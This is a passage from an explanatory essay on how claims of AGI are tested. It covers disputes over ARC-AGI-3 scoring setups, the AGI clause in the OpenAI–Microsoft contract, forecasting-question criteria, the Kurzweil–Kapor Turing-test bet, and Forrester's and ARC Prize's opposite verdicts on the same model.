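That score came with a condition that had already caused an argument. The standard setup erases a model's reasoning between moves, leaving it only the notes it writes down. OpenAI objected in July and ran GPT-5.6 Sol itself, using tools that preserved the reasoning and summarised older material. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%, which put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at 30.2%.

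Chollet responded with a rule that bans software built specially for the test but allows settings available to every customer, as long as the company reports them and their cost. The rule makes sense because, in tests before the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a program hand-made for that game, but zero on an unfamiliar game.

The foundation now publishes both results. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they still put different models ahead. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with its maker's memory tools, but in the standard setup it scores 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%.

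OpenAI has a reasonable case, but ARC Prize wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup. No public model had met that published condition by December 2026.

The foundation would not have called Astra AGI even with a perfect score, because it had said at the launch that such a score would not prove AGI. In September it pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported.

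One result from the 2026 contest supports this caution. A model with only 76 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than a chatbot has, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The previous year's winner scored 24%, though on the private puzzles. If a system this small can do that well, the puzzles must test something much narrower than general intelligence.

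### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract

Nobody loses anything if people reject tests of this kind. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft was different, because large payments depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights originally covered only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. A declaration would have helped OpenAI and hurt Microsoft, so the board had an interest in the outcome.

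In December 2024 the press reported that the two companies had a more measurable standard, an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Accountants can audit profit, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that it is the wrong measure, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can also earn billions. The test could also miss highly capable models, because a company that spends all its revenue on training the next model reports no profit.

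OpenAI and Microsoft changed the arrangement in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after AGI. This removed the conflict of interest, and much less depended on the answer. But the announcement did not say what criteria the panel would use, so the experts would have faced the same dispute as everyone else about what counts as AGI.

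Since April 2026 the payments have had a fixed end date in 2030, so the panel's verdict no longer affects them. Two companies with good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake tried a board's judgment, a profit figure and a panel before choosing a date. This is strong evidence that AGI is hard to define for a contract, although OpenAI's wish to sell through Amazon also drove the renegotiation.

### Forecasting questions and bets

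Forecasting sites can't avoid the problem in this way, because a question about AGI needs written conditions that decide whether it has happened. Metaculus has two long-running questions. For "weakly general" AI, a single system has to do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, at the standard of a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest
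- score 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns
- beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The stronger question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to identify the machine, and to score highly on a broad academic exam and on programming problems. The system must also control a robot that can build a detailed model Ferrari from the instructions.

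These conditions set a minimum for every ability, so a system that is brilliant at mathematics but can't finish the model car fails. They are much clearer than anything executives have offered, but they are partly out of date. Leading models passed the academic exam some time ago, and the Loebner contest has closed, so someone would have to judge what might have won its silver medal. The model car now probably matters more than any mental ability on the list, whereas the Hendrycks score leaves out physical skill altogether. The two tests could easily produce opposite results for the same system.

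An older bet shows how much can depend on a test's exact rules. In 2002 Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, with $20,000 at stake. Their rules require three judges to each interview every contestant for two hours. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* reports a 2025 experiment in which people chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and took the AI for the human 73% of the time. Many people would call that passing the Turing test, but it doesn't meet the terms of Kurzweil's bet.

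Traders on the betting markets Kalshi and Polymarket have been able to bet on whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI. An announcement is easier to verify than the arrival of AGI, but such a bet is about publicity rather than technology. Announcements can also be ambiguous. Greg Brockman offered only a personal opinion at the Astra launch, so the outcome of a bet could depend on whether the market's rules count an opinion as an announcement.

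### Tests that people pass over or reject

For decades, passing the Turing test seemed a strong sign of AGI. After GPT-4.5 passed it, critics pointed out that leading models still miscounted the letters in "strawberry". ARC-AGI has gone through the same cycle twice, and a third time seems likely. Sarma and colleagues found that models often max out leading benchmarks within two years, sometimes because the answers had leaked into their training data. The researchers recommend tests with new questions every month and examiners who don't work for AI companies.

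Sceptics sometimes change their criteria for AGI just because a machine has met them, but researchers can also learn from a machine's success that a task needed less intelligence than they had thought. This happened when Deep Blue won at chess without being able to do anything else. The ARC Prize Foundation at least said in advance that a perfect score on ARC-AGI would not prove that a model is AGI, so the test can only rule a model out. The Hendrycks score is more ambitious, because a model that reaches 100% is AGI by definition.

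A bigger obstacle is that nobody has the authority to choose a test. In September the research firm Forrester judged GPT-6 Astra by criteria it had published 13 months earlier and concluded that AGI had arrived, in a report titled *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Forrester thought Astra only just met the requirement for learning by itself and was weak at collaborating. The firm deserves credit for keeping to its criteria when it could have raised them. The foundation behind ARC-AGI had also stated its position in advance, but it looked at the same model in the same month and reached the opposite conclusion.

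Companies can ignore test results or quote whichever ones suit them. OpenAI reported in its launch announcement that Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Jensen Huang did not mention a test in his post three days later. The US government could impose a definition, but its September order on "Super Intelligence" only renamed ordinary AI.

Headlines also leave out the conditions. In the spring, Semafor ran a story on ARC-AGI-3 headlined *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. In the text, Chollet claimed only that rapidly rising scores would represent real progress towards AGI. Readers who remembered only the headline could reasonably have concluded in September that the test had signalled AGI's arrival.

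### Checking a claim against a stated test

A test can be useful without settling what AGI means. Forrester and the ARC Prize Foundation disagree about whether Astra is AGI, but they mostly agree about what it can do. Forrester acknowledges that its standard is low, while the foundation wants evidence from tasks more open-ended than its games. Huang gave no standard, so his claim can't be compared with either of theirs.

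Published test conditions also let outsiders catch a misleading number. When OpenAI reported 99.9%, journalists could find the 62.7% from the standard setup, learn why the two differed and decide which mattered for their purpose, but only because the foundation had published its method and run the model itself.

Stated tests also expose their designers' mistakes. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize expected people to remain more efficient than AI, which would need many more attempts even when it eventually won. Six months later Astra, using its memory tools, needed on average about half as many actions per level as the median person, and ARC Prize reported that its hypothesis had been wrong. People on either side of the wider debate about AGI don't often have to admit such mistakes, because they seldom say what would count against their claims.

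Khoja gave an 80% chance that a model would score 95% by the end of 2030. Checking that forecast will require someone to grade the models, preferably someone who didn't help write the definition.
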